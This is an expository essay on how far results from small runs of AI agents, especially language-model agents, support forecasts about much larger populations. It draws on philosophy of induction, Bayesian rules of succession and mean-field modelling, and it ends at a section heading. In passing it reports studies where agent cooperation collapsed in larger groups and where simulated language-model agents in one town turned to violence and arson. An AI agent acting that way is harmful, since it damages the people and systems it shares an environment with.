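# Inductive reasoning about emergent behaviour in large multi-agent systems

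## What is being inferred, and from what

Inductive reasoning draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. People who study crowds, markets or populations of AI programs rely on it because they can usually watch only small groups for a limited time, and must judge from these what a much larger system will do. Suppose a designer has built software agents that share a resource, such as an online service with limited capacity. The designer has watched 100 runs with eight agents in each, and in every run the agents cooperated by holding back enough to keep the service working. The designer must now judge how a system of 10,000 agents will behave.

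An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions in response to its surroundings, such as a commuter picking a road or a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind chatbots) playing a role. A *run* is one complete history of a system, such as a jury trial from opening statements to verdict or a simulation from the first move to the last. *Population size*, or N, is the number of agents that interact in one system, and it is easy to overstate. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) points out that an earlier "large-scale" experiment had put its players in groups of four and told each player what only one other had done. Its N was therefore four, however many people took part. Likewise, a thousand copies of a chatbot that never affect one another are a thousand systems with N = 1. The designer has seen 800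 agents but only 100 runs, all of them at N = 8.

### Three extrapolations in one decision

A designer who releases the large system on this evidence extrapolates from some runs to more runs of the same kind, from a small N to a large one, and from the length of a test to the months or years the system will operate.

The 100 successes are good evidence about further runs of the same kind. If groups of eight failed to cooperate 3 per cent of the time, a streak that long would occur only about once in twenty attempts, so the failure rate is probably lower. But the designer's results are equally probable whether these agents cooperate at every N or cooperate up to N = 1,000 and collapse beyond it. Another 900 successful runs at N = 8 would lower the highest plausible failure rate at that size to about 0.3 per cent, but wouldn't help distinguish between these two hypotheses. Similarly, if every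 test run stopped after 100 rounds, no number of runs could provide evidence that cooperation lasts indefinitely rather than for only 500 rounds.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write strategies for games in which private and group interests conflict, some under selfish instructions and some under public-spirited ones. The same models then turned the strategies into code. The study simulated 512 users who tended to copy the set-ups of peers with higher payoffs, with 100 independent runs for each game and group size. Results were scored from 0 per cent, the worst total payoff a game allows, to 100 per cent, the best. In a game about contributing to a public good, groups of four ended at 65 per cent and groups of 64 at 4 per cent. The corresponding scores were 57 and 23 per cent in a game about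 averting a disaster, and 91 and 15 per cent in one about sharing a resource. The standard errors were about one point or less. Someone with only the four-player runs could have forecast the average of another hundred such runs very closely, but would have overestimated the 64-player results by between 34 and 76 points.

Part of the explanation lies in the games themselves. In the public-good game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n of it, where n is the size of the group. That is half a unit among four players and about 3 per cent of a unit among 64, so the same rule creates a weaker incentive to contribute in a larger group. Yet a weaker incentive need not change behaviour. Pereda and colleagues ran a similar game with 100 people and with 1,000, and cut the personal return on each contribution from 10 per cent in the smaller group to 1 per cent in the larger. Average contributions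 in the two groups were indistinguishable over 14 daily rounds, although there was only one group of each size. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* describes half a century of work in which researchers disagree even on the direction of the effect in people. Some expect less cooperation in larger groups, some expect more, and others expect a peak at intermediate sizes.

Pereda and colleagues' data also show that a result can hold for a larger group but not over time. Contributions followed a similar course with 100 people and with 1,000, rising for the first two or three rounds and then declining. Anyone who extrapolated from the first three days would therefore have been wrong about the second week.

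Short records can mislead in either direction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. In an earlier experiment, more than 200 students played between 20 and 30 repeated games each and defected earlier and earlier, and cooperation was projected to fall eventually to zero. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) followed 94 people who played up to 400 games each over 20 weekdays. Their defections came earlier for about a week, and then the timing stabilised. Roughly 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, at a cost to themselves, and that was enough to keep the rest from defecting still earlier.

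A reassuring start can be just as poor a guide. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents, and varied only the model. All ten agents survived in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents died out within four days, after a burst of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes and never voted on anything, but they also died out before the end. Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, so early observation is of some use, but five towns provide little evidence about which early signs to trust.

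Larger groups may also need longer runs. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, had agents choose between two equivalent opinions after seeing the opinions of everyone else in the group. The time to reach unanimity grew slowly with group size up to a critical size (about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o), and exponentially above it. If an experimenter enlarges such a group but keeps the old run length, and the agents fail to agree, the experimenter cannot tell whether they would have agreed given more time.

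### Parts and wholes

The designer's word "cooperated" describes a *collective outcome*, meaning what the whole system ends up doing. A jury's verdict is a collective outcome, and so is its failure to reach one. A software example is whether a post spreads to at least half of a network of 1,000 agents, which Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*.

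The outcome arises from *individual responses*. An individual response is the probability that one agent takes an action, given what it sees and remembers. For a driver, it might be the chance of braking when the car ahead slows down. Baumann and Starnini measured it for a language model by telling the model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, and asking 200 times whether it would share the post too. When one of the three accounts it followed had shared the post, the model shared a post about gun rights with probability 0.82, and each of three posts on migration and policing with probability at most 0.23. Outside small controlled experiments, such measurements are rarely possible with people.

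*Emergent behaviour* is a collective outcome that comes from interaction and is not apparent from agents studied singly. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, gives the example of a traffic jam, which nobody can understand by studying a single car (university statement by Quadir). In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli's team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) paired agents at random and rewarded them for picking the same word. Single agents running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. The team then used the measured responses of single agents to calculate what very large populations would do, so emergent behaviour is not necessarily unpredictable.

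An *aggregate statistic* summarises many agents in one figure, and quite different systems can share the same figure. Pereda and colleagues showed participants how contributions were distributed but not the average. These participants split into those who gave everything and those who gave nothing, yet their average stayed close to that of groups where most people gave middling amounts. In Emergence World, the Claude town had no crimes and the GPT-5-mini town had almost none, but everyone survived in the Claude town and nobody survived in the GPT-5-mini town.

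### Hume's problem and a narrower one

Philosophers have a more radical doubt about all such reasoning. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies our expectation that a loaf of bread will nourish us because similar-looking loaves have done so before. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume concluded that we make such inferences out of habit rather than reason. Many philosophers have tried to answer him, and a good number have accepted that no answer exists.

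Hume's argument is of little use to the designer because it counts equally against every extrapolation. If it undermines the forecast for 10,000 agents, it also undermines the forecast for the 101st run with eight, yet nobody would bet on the two at the same odds. The narrower question is which inductions have better support than others. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, also titled *The Problem of Induction*, doubts that any recipe could separate reliable inductions from unreliable ones, and stresses that an induction's worth depends on background information. For the designer, the relevant background is what people know about how size and time change the way agents interact.

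### Four ways to state uncertainty

A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Suppose the designer gives a prior of 50 per cent to the hypothesis that groups of eight always cooperate, and 50 per cent to the hypothesis that they cooperate in 95 per cent of runs. Under the second hypothesis, the probability of 100 successes in a row is only about 0.6 per cent, so after seeing them the designer's posterior for "always" is about 99 per cent. This large shift concerns only groups of eight.

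A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For the designer's true rate of cooperation at N = 8, a one-sided 95 per cent interval runs from 97 to 100 per cent. The 95 per cent is the procedure's success rate over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular range contains the true rate.

*Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) describes a *prediction interval* as a range for what a future sample may show, in contrast to an estimate of a fixed property of the population. For the designer's next 20 runs of eight agents, a 95 per cent prediction interval is 19 or 20 successes. If two of the 120 runs, past and future together, are failures and their order makes no difference, the chance that both fall among the last 20 is under 3 per cent,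 which is low enough to set aside. If there is only one failure, the chance that it falls among the last 20 is one in six, which is too high to set aside. As a share of runs, the prediction interval is 95 to 100 per cent. It is wider than the confidence interval because the results of the next 20 runs will also vary by chance.

Neither interval applies to 10,000 agents. A range for a new size would have to allow for how much outcomes vary between sizes, which runs at a single size cannot show.

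### Three views of what would justify the forecast

On one view, a long series of cooperative runs by itself supports the general claim, provided that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. On another, knowledge of the mechanism supports the claim, because someone who knows how each agent responds can calculate what many will do. Mean-field theory, for example, does this by replacing an agent's many interactions with the average state of the population. The most cautious view is that interaction at scale can produce outcomes we would not expect from either the earlier runs or the calculation, so somebody has to run or observe the large system itself.

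Holders of these views can accept all of the designer's data and still disagree on several points:

- whether results from small groups hold in large ones
- whether measurements of single agents can predict a population
- what aggregate statistics reveal about collective behaviour
- how much damage one counterexample does to a general claim
- which prior to adopt for a size that nobody has tested
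- how wide an interval to put around the forecast

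## The view that a record of past runs supports the general claim

The designer may be unable to say why the agents hold back, perhaps because they run on a language model that nobody understands in detail. But the designer still has 100 complete runs, and each includes every effect of the interaction among eight agents, even effects nobody would have thought to include in a calculation. People relied on fire and the tides for thousands of years before anyone could explain them. Even with an explanation, the designer would still need a track record, because researchers accept an account of a mechanism largely because its predictions have come true.

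### From 100 successes to the next run

A defender of the track record can also quantify the support it gives. The classic method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every run succeeds with the same unknown probability, independently of the others, and that before the first run every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

The rule can be derived by treating the unknown rate as the position of a marker dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each run is another random drop, which succeeds if it lands to the left of the marker. After n runs, the line holds n + 1 points including the marker, and these divide it into n + 2 gaps. Someone who knows only the order of the points should think the next drop equally likely to land in any gap. If s runs have succeeded, s + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of the marker, so the probability of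 another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the designer, with 100 successes in 100 runs, that is 101/102, or just over 99 per cent.

Forecasts for a long series are much weaker. After n successes in n runs, the probability that the next m all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The designer therefore has about an even chance of another 100 successes in a row, and a 9 per cent chance of another 1,000. The probability that such groups will always cooperate is zero. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces this result to the prior. A prior spread evenly over every possible rate gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 1, and no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

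In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a fix, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) sets out in modern form. His method reserves some prior probability for the hypothesis that every run succeeds and spreads the rest evenly over the possible success rates. If that hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, 100 successes raise it to 101/102. The chance of another 1,000 successes in a row is then 99 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when all the prior probability is spread evenly. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

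Laplace thought that other knowledge could change the odds drawn from a record alone. In his best-known example, he used 5,000 years of sunrises to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. As Zabell points out, Laplace immediately added that the odds were far greater for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons. The English logician Augustus De Morgan likewise called such figures minima, which other knowledge might raise. Both had in mind knowledge that favours regularity, whereas a designer who learns that crowding weakens the incentive to hold back has reason to lower the figure.

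### What exchangeability buys

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that the assumption of a fixed but unknown rate can rest on something weaker than a claim about the mechanism. A series of observations is *exchangeable* for someone who thinks that their order makes no difference to their probability. A designer who expects two failures in 100 runs, for instance, would think the failures as likely to be the first two runs as the last two. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of successes and failures exchangeable must, to be consistent, treat them as independent draws with one fixed, unknown rate. The prior is then that person's opinion about the rate.

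The theorem turns Hume's vague assumption that the future resembles the past into a definite judgement that the designer can examine. It also implies that the starting opinion matters less as the record grows. A sceptic might begin as if five successes and five failures had already occurred. After the designer's 100 successful runs, the sceptic puts the chance of another success at 105/110, or 95 per cent, and after 1,000 successful runs at 99.5 per cent. The sceptic and a follower of Laplace end up with similar probabilities, and neither needs to know how the agents work.

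The theorem requires an endless series of runs. If the designer knew that exactly one of two runs would succeed, the order would make no difference, yet a success in the first would guarantee a failure in the second. Zabell gives an exact counterpart for a finite series, in which the runs resemble balls drawn without replacement from an urn of unknown contents. A designer who can restart the system as often as necessary can reasonably use the endless version.

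Still, the designer has to judge that the runs are exchangeable before doing the calculation. The older Stanford Encyclopedia article on induction reports the statistician Persi Diaconis's remark that to make use of exchangeability one must believe in it. Diaconis's example is a basketball player whose aim improves with practice, so late shots are more likely to go in than early ones. The designer's runs also fail to be exchangeable if the agents carry memories from one run to the next. If each run starts with fresh copies of the same agents under the same conditions, the judgement is sound.

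De Finetti's example of a bent coin shows how little knowledge this requires. Someone who has never tossed the coin may not know how its shape affects the result, but they only need to believe that the shape stays the same from toss to toss. Similarly, the designer need not know what makes eight agents cooperate, but has to believe that the cause remains in place.

### A run with 10,000 agents

Increasing the number of agents may change the conditions that produced cooperation. A thought experiment can reveal whether the designer regards the large run as exchangeable with the others. Suppose there are 101 runs, 100 with eight agents and one with 10,000, and a colleague reports that exactly one of them failed. If all 101 are exchangeable, the chance that the large run failed is 1 in 101. Few people would put the chance that low, especially after seeing how much worse the larger groups did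 in the public-good game.

*Partial exchangeability* is a weaker judgement and easier to defend. As Leonetti (2016) defines it, the order of observations makes no difference within each class, but the classes may differ from one another. If each population size is a class, each has its own unknown rate. The runs at N = 8 are then evidence about N = 10,000 only to the extent that the designer already believes the two rates are connected.

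Suppose the designer gives even odds that both sizes share one success rate, and otherwise regards every rate for the large system as equally likely. The forecast for the first large run is then halfway between 101/102 and 1/2, or 74.5 per cent. After 1,000 successes at N = 8 it would be 74.95 per cent, and further successes at that size could never raise it above 75 per cent. The small runs are equally probable whether or not the sizes share a rate, so they cannot change the designer's even odds on that question.

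### Most large samples resemble their population

The philosophers Donald Williams, in 1947, and David Stove, in 1986, tried to justify induction without any prior. Campbell and Franklin (2004) defend their argument in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*. The argument begins with a barrel of 100 balls, 99 of them red. Someone who knows only this should be 99 per cent confident of drawing a red one. Williams applied the same reasoning to samples. Most possible large samples from a population have roughly the same make-up as the population, so a large sample that someone has taken probably does too.

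The designer's population is all the runs the eight-agent system could produce. Whatever share of them succeed, at least about 95 per cent of the possible sets of 100 runs have a success rate within ten percentage points of that share. Every run in the designer's set of 100 succeeded, so the designer may conclude that the true share is probably at least 90 per cent.

Critics have attacked the last step. Henderson reports the philosopher Ian Hacking's point that a method can be right for most samples without probably being right about the particular sample in hand. Inferring the second from the first requires a prior, which Williams and Stove had hoped to avoid.

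Another objection bears more directly on size. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction*, argues that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption of randomness. Another critic, Marcus Giaquinto, imagined that many ravens are white but live in remote regions where observers seldom see them. Most large samples of ravens would still be representative, but the samples people actually collect would not be. The designer is in a worse position than these observers, because they might see a white raven, whereas a method that only ever starts eight agents can never produce a system of 10,000. The 100 runs are therefore not a random sample of systems of all sizes.

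Campbell and Franklin reply that we can infer from a sample without knowing that it is random. Someone who always takes ball number 85 from the barrel is not choosing at random, but should still expect it to be red unless there is reason to think that ball 85 is unusual. On their account, defeating the inference takes a positive reason to suspect a difference, not just the possibility of one. This is a good reply to a general sceptic, since chemists who measure the specific gravity of a new substance don't repeat the measurement on every continent.

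But the same rule counts against the designer. Campbell and Franklin accept that a pollster who surveys a single suburb has reason to distrust the result, because people in different suburbs are known to vote differently. Population size is similar, since larger groups of agents have behaved differently from smaller ones in experiments. Even the argument's defenders should therefore not extend it from eight agents to 10,000. The pollster can address the problem by sampling each kind of suburb, and the designer could do so by running the system at several sizes.

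### Goodman's riddle with size in place of time

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem for every argument that relies on a record alone. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before that date. Every emerald observed before the date is both green and grue. The same observations therefore seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about the colour of emeralds first observed later.

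The designer's record has the same ambiguity. Let a run "cooplapse" if it has fewer than 1,000 agents and they cooperate, or if it has 1,000 or more and cooperation collapses. All 100 runs had fewer than 1,000 agents and cooperated, so all 100 also cooplapsed. If the designer applies the rule of succession regardless of size, the probability that 10,000 agents will cooperate is 101/102. By the same rule, the probability that they will cooplapse, which for them means collapse, is also 101/102. These figures can't both be right, so at most one of the two descriptions can be exchangeable across sizes, and the record doesn't show which, if either, is. The sampling argument has the same problem. Oseroff (2017), in *a brief response to dr eugene earnshaw*, notes that critics have long objected that it supports conclusions about "grue" and "green" equally well.

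Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. Speakers who started with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen" (blue if observed before the date, green otherwise), would need to mention a date to define "green". He instead favoured "green" because of what he called entrenchment. People have long used "green" in generalisations about new cases and have never used "grue" that way.

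Entrenchment counts against "cooplapse", because nobody has used the word before and there is no special reason to choose 1,000 agents rather than 900 or 5,000. But the designer's worry doesn't depend on an exact threshold. "These agents cooperate up to some size and then stop" is a familiar kind of claim. Engineers rate bridges and servers for a maximum load, and groups of language-model agents choosing between two opinions also had a critical size. No comparable experience connects an emerald's colour with the date someone first looks at it. Entrenchment gives a good reason to expect green emeralds, but much less reason to expect cooperation at every size.

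Someone might reply that a regularity without limits is more natural than one that stops at a certain point. Henderson quotes the philosopher John Foster, who argues that a law restricted to one period would be more mysterious than one that holds at all times. This is plausible for time but less so for size, because adding agents can change what each one gains by cooperating, as it did in the public-good game. Such a change would be an ordinary explanation for a limit on cooperation.

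In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that facts about the subject determine whether a generalisation is good. "Some men are mortal, so all men are" is a reasonable inference, and "some men are Greek, so all men are" is not, although the two have the same form. Marie Curie generalised from a few specks of radium chloride, the only sample then known, to the crystals of all radium chloride. Norton thinks her inference was strong because nineteenth-century researchers had already learned which properties of crystals are the same in every sample. The designer has far more runs than Curie had specks, but needs a comparable fact about which properties of a system stay the same as agents are added, and cannot learn it from runs that all have eight agents.

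## The view that knowledge of the mechanism supports it

The history behind Curie's inference about radium chloride, which Norton follows closely in *The Material Theory of Induction*, suggests the kind of fact the designer should look for.

### Facts that license an inference

Norton argues that facts justify an inductive inference only within their own subject, so no general rule separates good inductions from bad ones. A grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but a chemist would not conclude that every grain is, since salt can also form eight-sided crystals. The chemist can, however, infer from one grain that all the others have the same crystal system, a classification based on the lengths and angles of a crystal's axes. Crystallographers took generations to find a description that generalizes in this way, and once they had it, one good sample was nearly enough to support a conclusion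 about the rest.

Around 1800 the French mineralogist René Just Haüy offered as a reason that each crystalline substance consists of tiny blocks of a single shape. If that were strictly true, chemists could deduce the crystal form of every sample of a substance from one. But some substances crystallise in more than one system, as carbon does in graphite and diamond, so chemists could say only that a substance *generally* has one form. The step from one sample to all of them was therefore inductive, but chemists knew exactly how it might fail. Curie guarded against this failure by reporting that radium chloride had the same crystals as barium chloride, a close chemical relative. If radium chloride turned out to have a second form, barium chloride would probably have it too, and her statement would still be true.

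For Norton, then, people reduce the risk in an induction by investigating the fact it depends on. So the designer should ask what keeps the agents cooperating instead of counting runs. If the service cuts off any agent that exceeds a quota, however many agents there are, a handful of runs might be enough. But if each agent holds back because it can see seven others doing so, the designer has found a condition that will change in the large system.

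Norton also objects to assigning probabilities to inductions by default. Probabilities suit radioactive decay and casino games because chance governs those systems in a known way. By that standard, the designer's figure of 101/102 for the next run is justified only to the extent that there are reasons to think the runs behave like independent draws.

### The regress objection

The facts that license inductions are general, and people learn general facts by earlier inductions, which need licences too. Norton (2013), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, discusses versions of this objection by Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha, John Worrall and Thomas Kelly. Kelly imagines someone who knows only what they have observed and what follows from it by deduction. This person has no general fact to license a first induction, and so apparently can never make one.

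Norton replies in part that a regress of facts is much less troubling than a regress of rules. Anyone who justifies one rule of induction by a second, and the second by a third, soon runs out of rules. But we can explain why a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C tell us about all bismuth. Samples of one element generally share such properties because they consist of the same kind of atoms in the same arrangement. Further questions lead into chemistry and atomic physics. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton 2024) traces the support for the conservation of energy in the same way. Hermann von Helmholtz's lectures on it in the winter of 1862–63 covered falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, each of which had its own experimental record.

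Norton also argues that the claims of a mature science hold one another up like the stones of an arch, rather than each resting only on claims closer to observation, as in a tower. Newton's law of gravity gives astronomers a reason to fit an ellipse to a planet's observed positions, and the planets' elliptical orbits are in turn evidence for the law. Nobody can build an arch by simply stacking stones, and scientists likewise adopt some hypotheses provisionally, use them to justify inferences, and look for independent support later. Norton doubts that Kelly's first induction ever took place.

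A critic might answer that the parts of a consistent fiction also support one another. Norton, replying to commentators in *Book Forum*, accepts that no simple proof shows that a mature science is secure, and that people have to check it part by part. He adds that any scientist who found an unsupported part would gain a great deal by exposing it, so a science that stays stable for a long time probably has none. This is a reasonable defence of chemistry, but it helps the designer less, because research on populations of language-model agents is only a few years old and its general claims often rest on a few experiments with particular models. A designer who relies on one of these claims is using a provisional hypothesis that still needs support.

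### Comparing mechanisms without knowing the answer

Even a designer who knows why eight agents cooperate must still find out whether the same mechanism will operate among 10,000. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this kind of problem in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, mainly by looking at how animals are used to study human disease.

Steel rejects what he calls simple induction, the policy of assuming that a result carries over unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Campbell and Franklin defended a similar rule for samples. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that simple induction gives the most freedom to people who know the least about two populations, because they will know of few differences between them.

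But demanding evidence of similarity leads to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To show that rats are a good guide to how a substance affects people, a researcher seems to need to know already how it affects people, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first trace the animal's mechanism stage by stage. They then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that every effect must pass through. If the two match at such a bottleneck, any earlier differences have not blocked the effect.

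His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it have more liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and deliberately exposing volunteers would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the toxin. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the toxin harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. The toxin also produced a characteristic mutation in living rats, and researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to the toxin's effect on humans, without tracing the whole process in a living person.

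This method supports modest conclusions. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's theorem shows only that a cause works in the same direction in the new population, not how large its effect is. The theorem also assumes that the cause doesn't act through other routes that push the opposite way. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. For instance, the designer's 100 successes fit both the quota explanation and the one in which agents copy each other.

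Other agents can influence a software agent only through the inputs it receives, such as messages or a reading of how busy the service is. The designer can therefore give a single agent the inputs that a system of 10,000 might produce, and record how the agent responds, before that system exists.

### Predicting what nobody has tried

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes attributive from predictive extrapolation. The comparison of rats with people was attributive, because the people had already eaten mouldy food, some had developed cancer, and researchers wanted to know what had caused it. In predictive extrapolation, neither the cause nor its effects have yet occurred in the population of interest. Khosrowi argues that Steel's method seldom helps in such cases, at least with the statistical data that economists prefer.

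Khosrowi gives the example of a programme that reduced malaria in one region by handing out insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. In a region where nobody has a net, there can be no statistics on what people do with them. Researchers could find out by handing some out, but they would then be running the experiment in the new region rather than extrapolating to it. The designer's system of 10,000 agents is like the region without nets, because there are no data on it.

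Khosrowi suggests some partial remedies, such as catching mosquitoes in the new region and testing the insecticide on them, or asking residents what they would do with a net. The residents' answers may be unreliable, since people can overestimate their own diligence or say whatever will get them a free net. The designer is in a better position, because they can test the actual agents rather than ask them, and can repeat each test hundreds of times.

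Another remedy is to make the new system resemble the old one. Russo recounts how the US Federal Communications Commission designed its auctions of broadcasting licences in 1993 and 1994. Experimenters tried several sets of rules in the laboratory, and the set that the commission adopted worked as expected in the real auction. The commission could impose the tested rules on real bidders, which must have helped this prediction about a new system succeed. The designer of the 10,000-agent system could go further and divide it into 1,250 separate groups of eight agents, each with its own share of the service. The forecast would then be about more runs of a familiar kind. With a failure rate of 1 in 102, about a dozen groups would fail, and the rest would carry on. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's method the best analysis of such inferences so far,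 but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it.

The circle may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) treats the problem as a matter of degree, since the original evidence contributes less the more someone learns about the new population directly. If the designer can forecast the behaviour of 10,000 agents from measurements of single agents alone, then on Khosrowi's account the designer is no longer extrapolating from the 100 runs. That would disappoint a government that had paid for an expensive trial, but the designer only wants an accurate forecast. The designer could still use the runs to test the calculation, which should also give the right answer for eight agents.

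### Why large averages become predictable

Mean-field theory is the clearest example of such a calculation. Its central step is to replace the many influences on each individual with a single average. The French physicist Pierre Weiss introduced this step in 1907 to explain magnets, in which a huge number of atoms influence one another. It also works for agents that respond to the population's overall behaviour.

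If agents ignore each other and each is equally likely to hold back or take too much, there is a 29 per cent chance that at least six in a group of eight make the same choice. In a population of 10,000 such agents, the share that holds back falls between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. If holding back scores +1 and taking too much scores −1, the average score of N agents has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 0.35 for eight agents and 0.01 for 10,000.

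Agents that respond to each other can still be nearly independent in a large population. If one agent unexpectedly takes too much, the average score falls by only 2/N. With 10,000 agents, this hardly changes anyone else's behaviour, so the chance deviations of different agents still mostly cancel. The average therefore follows an almost fixed path, with fluctuations of order 1/√N.

Random variations in the agents' behaviour do not cancel out if something affects all the agents at once. Suppose the agents run on the same language model and its supplier changes it from time to time, so that any two agents' scores have a correlation of just 0.01. If every agent's score has the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the average score can never fall below a tenth of that, even with a million agents.

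Apart from such shared shocks, the calculation needs three main conditions:

- The agents respond in similar ways, or belong to a few types in known proportions, and no single agent has much influence on the average.
- The agents mix broadly, so that each responds to the whole population or to a large random sample of it.
- The forecast covers a fixed length of time. For any such period, a large enough population will stay close to the calculated path, but over an unlimited period even very unlikely coincidences will eventually happen.

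### A population that follows the majority

Suppose the designer's agents tend to do what most others do. Let *m* be the average score, which runs from −1 when nobody holds back to +1 when everybody does. An agent holds back with probability (1 + tanh(β*m*))/2, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 and levels off at −1 and +1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If three quarters of the population hold back, *m* is 0.5. An agent with β = 0.5 then holds back with probability 0.62, and one with β = 2 with probability 0.88.

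The expected score of an agent that follows this rule is tanh(β*m*). In a large population, the average after everyone has reconsidered will be very close to that figure. The population therefore settles only where the rule gives back the same average, which means that

*m* = tanh(β*m*).

With β = 0.5, the only solution is *m* = 0. If 75 per cent of the agents hold back at first and all of them reconsider together in each round, the share falls to 62 per cent, then 56, then 53, and ends at 50. The agents follow the majority too weakly to maintain it.

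With β = 2, the same starting share rises from 75 per cent to 88, then 95, then 97, and settles at about 98, where the average score is about 0.96. By symmetry, there is another stable solution at −0.96, where only 2 per cent hold back. An even split is also a solution, but it is unstable because a small lead for either side roughly doubles each time everyone reconsiders.

The population's behaviour changes at β = 1. The curve tanh(β*m*) has slope β at *m* = 0, so it rises above the line *m* and then crosses it again only if β is greater than 1. A small change in individual behaviour, say from β = 0.9 to β = 1.1, can therefore change the kind of outcome the population reaches. At exactly β = 1, chance fluctuations also shrink more slowly than 1/√N, because the tendency of a small majority to return to an even split is very weak.

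The equation does not contain N, so as long as β stays the same, the result for 10,000 agents also holds for a million, with smaller fluctuations. A constant β would be the kind of fact the designer needs. The calculation also fits Norton's view of probability, because we have specific reasons to think that the agents' choices behave like chance events. Real agents may not meet these conditions, and researchers have begun to test mean-field forecasts on populations of language-model agents.

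### Where the calculation stops working

When β = 2, the equation has two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one occurs. If 52 per cent of 10,000 agents hold back at first, the lead is well beyond the usual chance fluctuations, and the population will almost certainly end with 98 per cent holding back. If the population starts evenly split, chance produces a small lead one way or the other, and within about eight rounds nearly everyone is on the same side. Mean-field theory can then predict a large majority, but not which side will have it.

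Neither outcome is strictly permanent, because enough agents may happen to go against the majority at the same time. Suppose eight agents with β = 2 all hold back at first and reconsider one at a time in random order, with eight decisions to a round. The majority switches to taking too much after about 280 rounds on average. The wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, increasing about tenfold for every seven added. With 100 agents it is more than a million billion rounds.

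In this model, the large system is safer than the small one if most of its agents start out cooperating. This is the opposite of what happened in the public-good game, and the designer could not have learned it by counting successes. But if most agents start out defecting, defection will last just as long. The designer can also use the 100 runs to check the model. If each run lasted 100 rounds, the model predicts that more than a quarter of the groups would have switched. None did, so either the agents follow the majority more strongly than β = 2 implies or something else keeps them cooperating.

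Strong local structure is a more serious problem, because it can make the forecast wrong even over short periods. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each follows only its two neighbours, again with β = 2. Mean-field theory still gives a majority of 98 per cent, but the ring breaks up into blocks of agreeing agents, averaging about eight agents each, and roughly half the population ends up on each side. A ring of 10,000 would contain about 1,200 blocks, while a ring of eight would be unanimous about 65 per cent of the time. Anyone who watched only the small ring would probably expect the agents in the large one to agree as well.

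Finally, the agents' responses may change with N. In the public-good game, the personal return on a contribution fell as the group grew. A language model that reads about thousands of other agents may also follow the majority less closely than one that reads about seven.

Trott recounts Steel's human example of a change that altered the mechanism itself. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both rich and poor villagers benefited. But growing two crops required quicker harvests, so landowners began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Wages declined, as did the feasts and bonuses that wealthy farmers had used to keep their workers loyal. Even someone who understood the old village economy perfectly would have made the wrong forecast.

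The designer could make the same kind of mistake by measuring β = 2 in groups of eight agents and using that value for a group of 10,000. The calculation would predict that 98 per cent of the agents hold back. If the larger crowd had reduced β to 0.5, only half of them would hold back.

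## The view that a large system has to be run or observed

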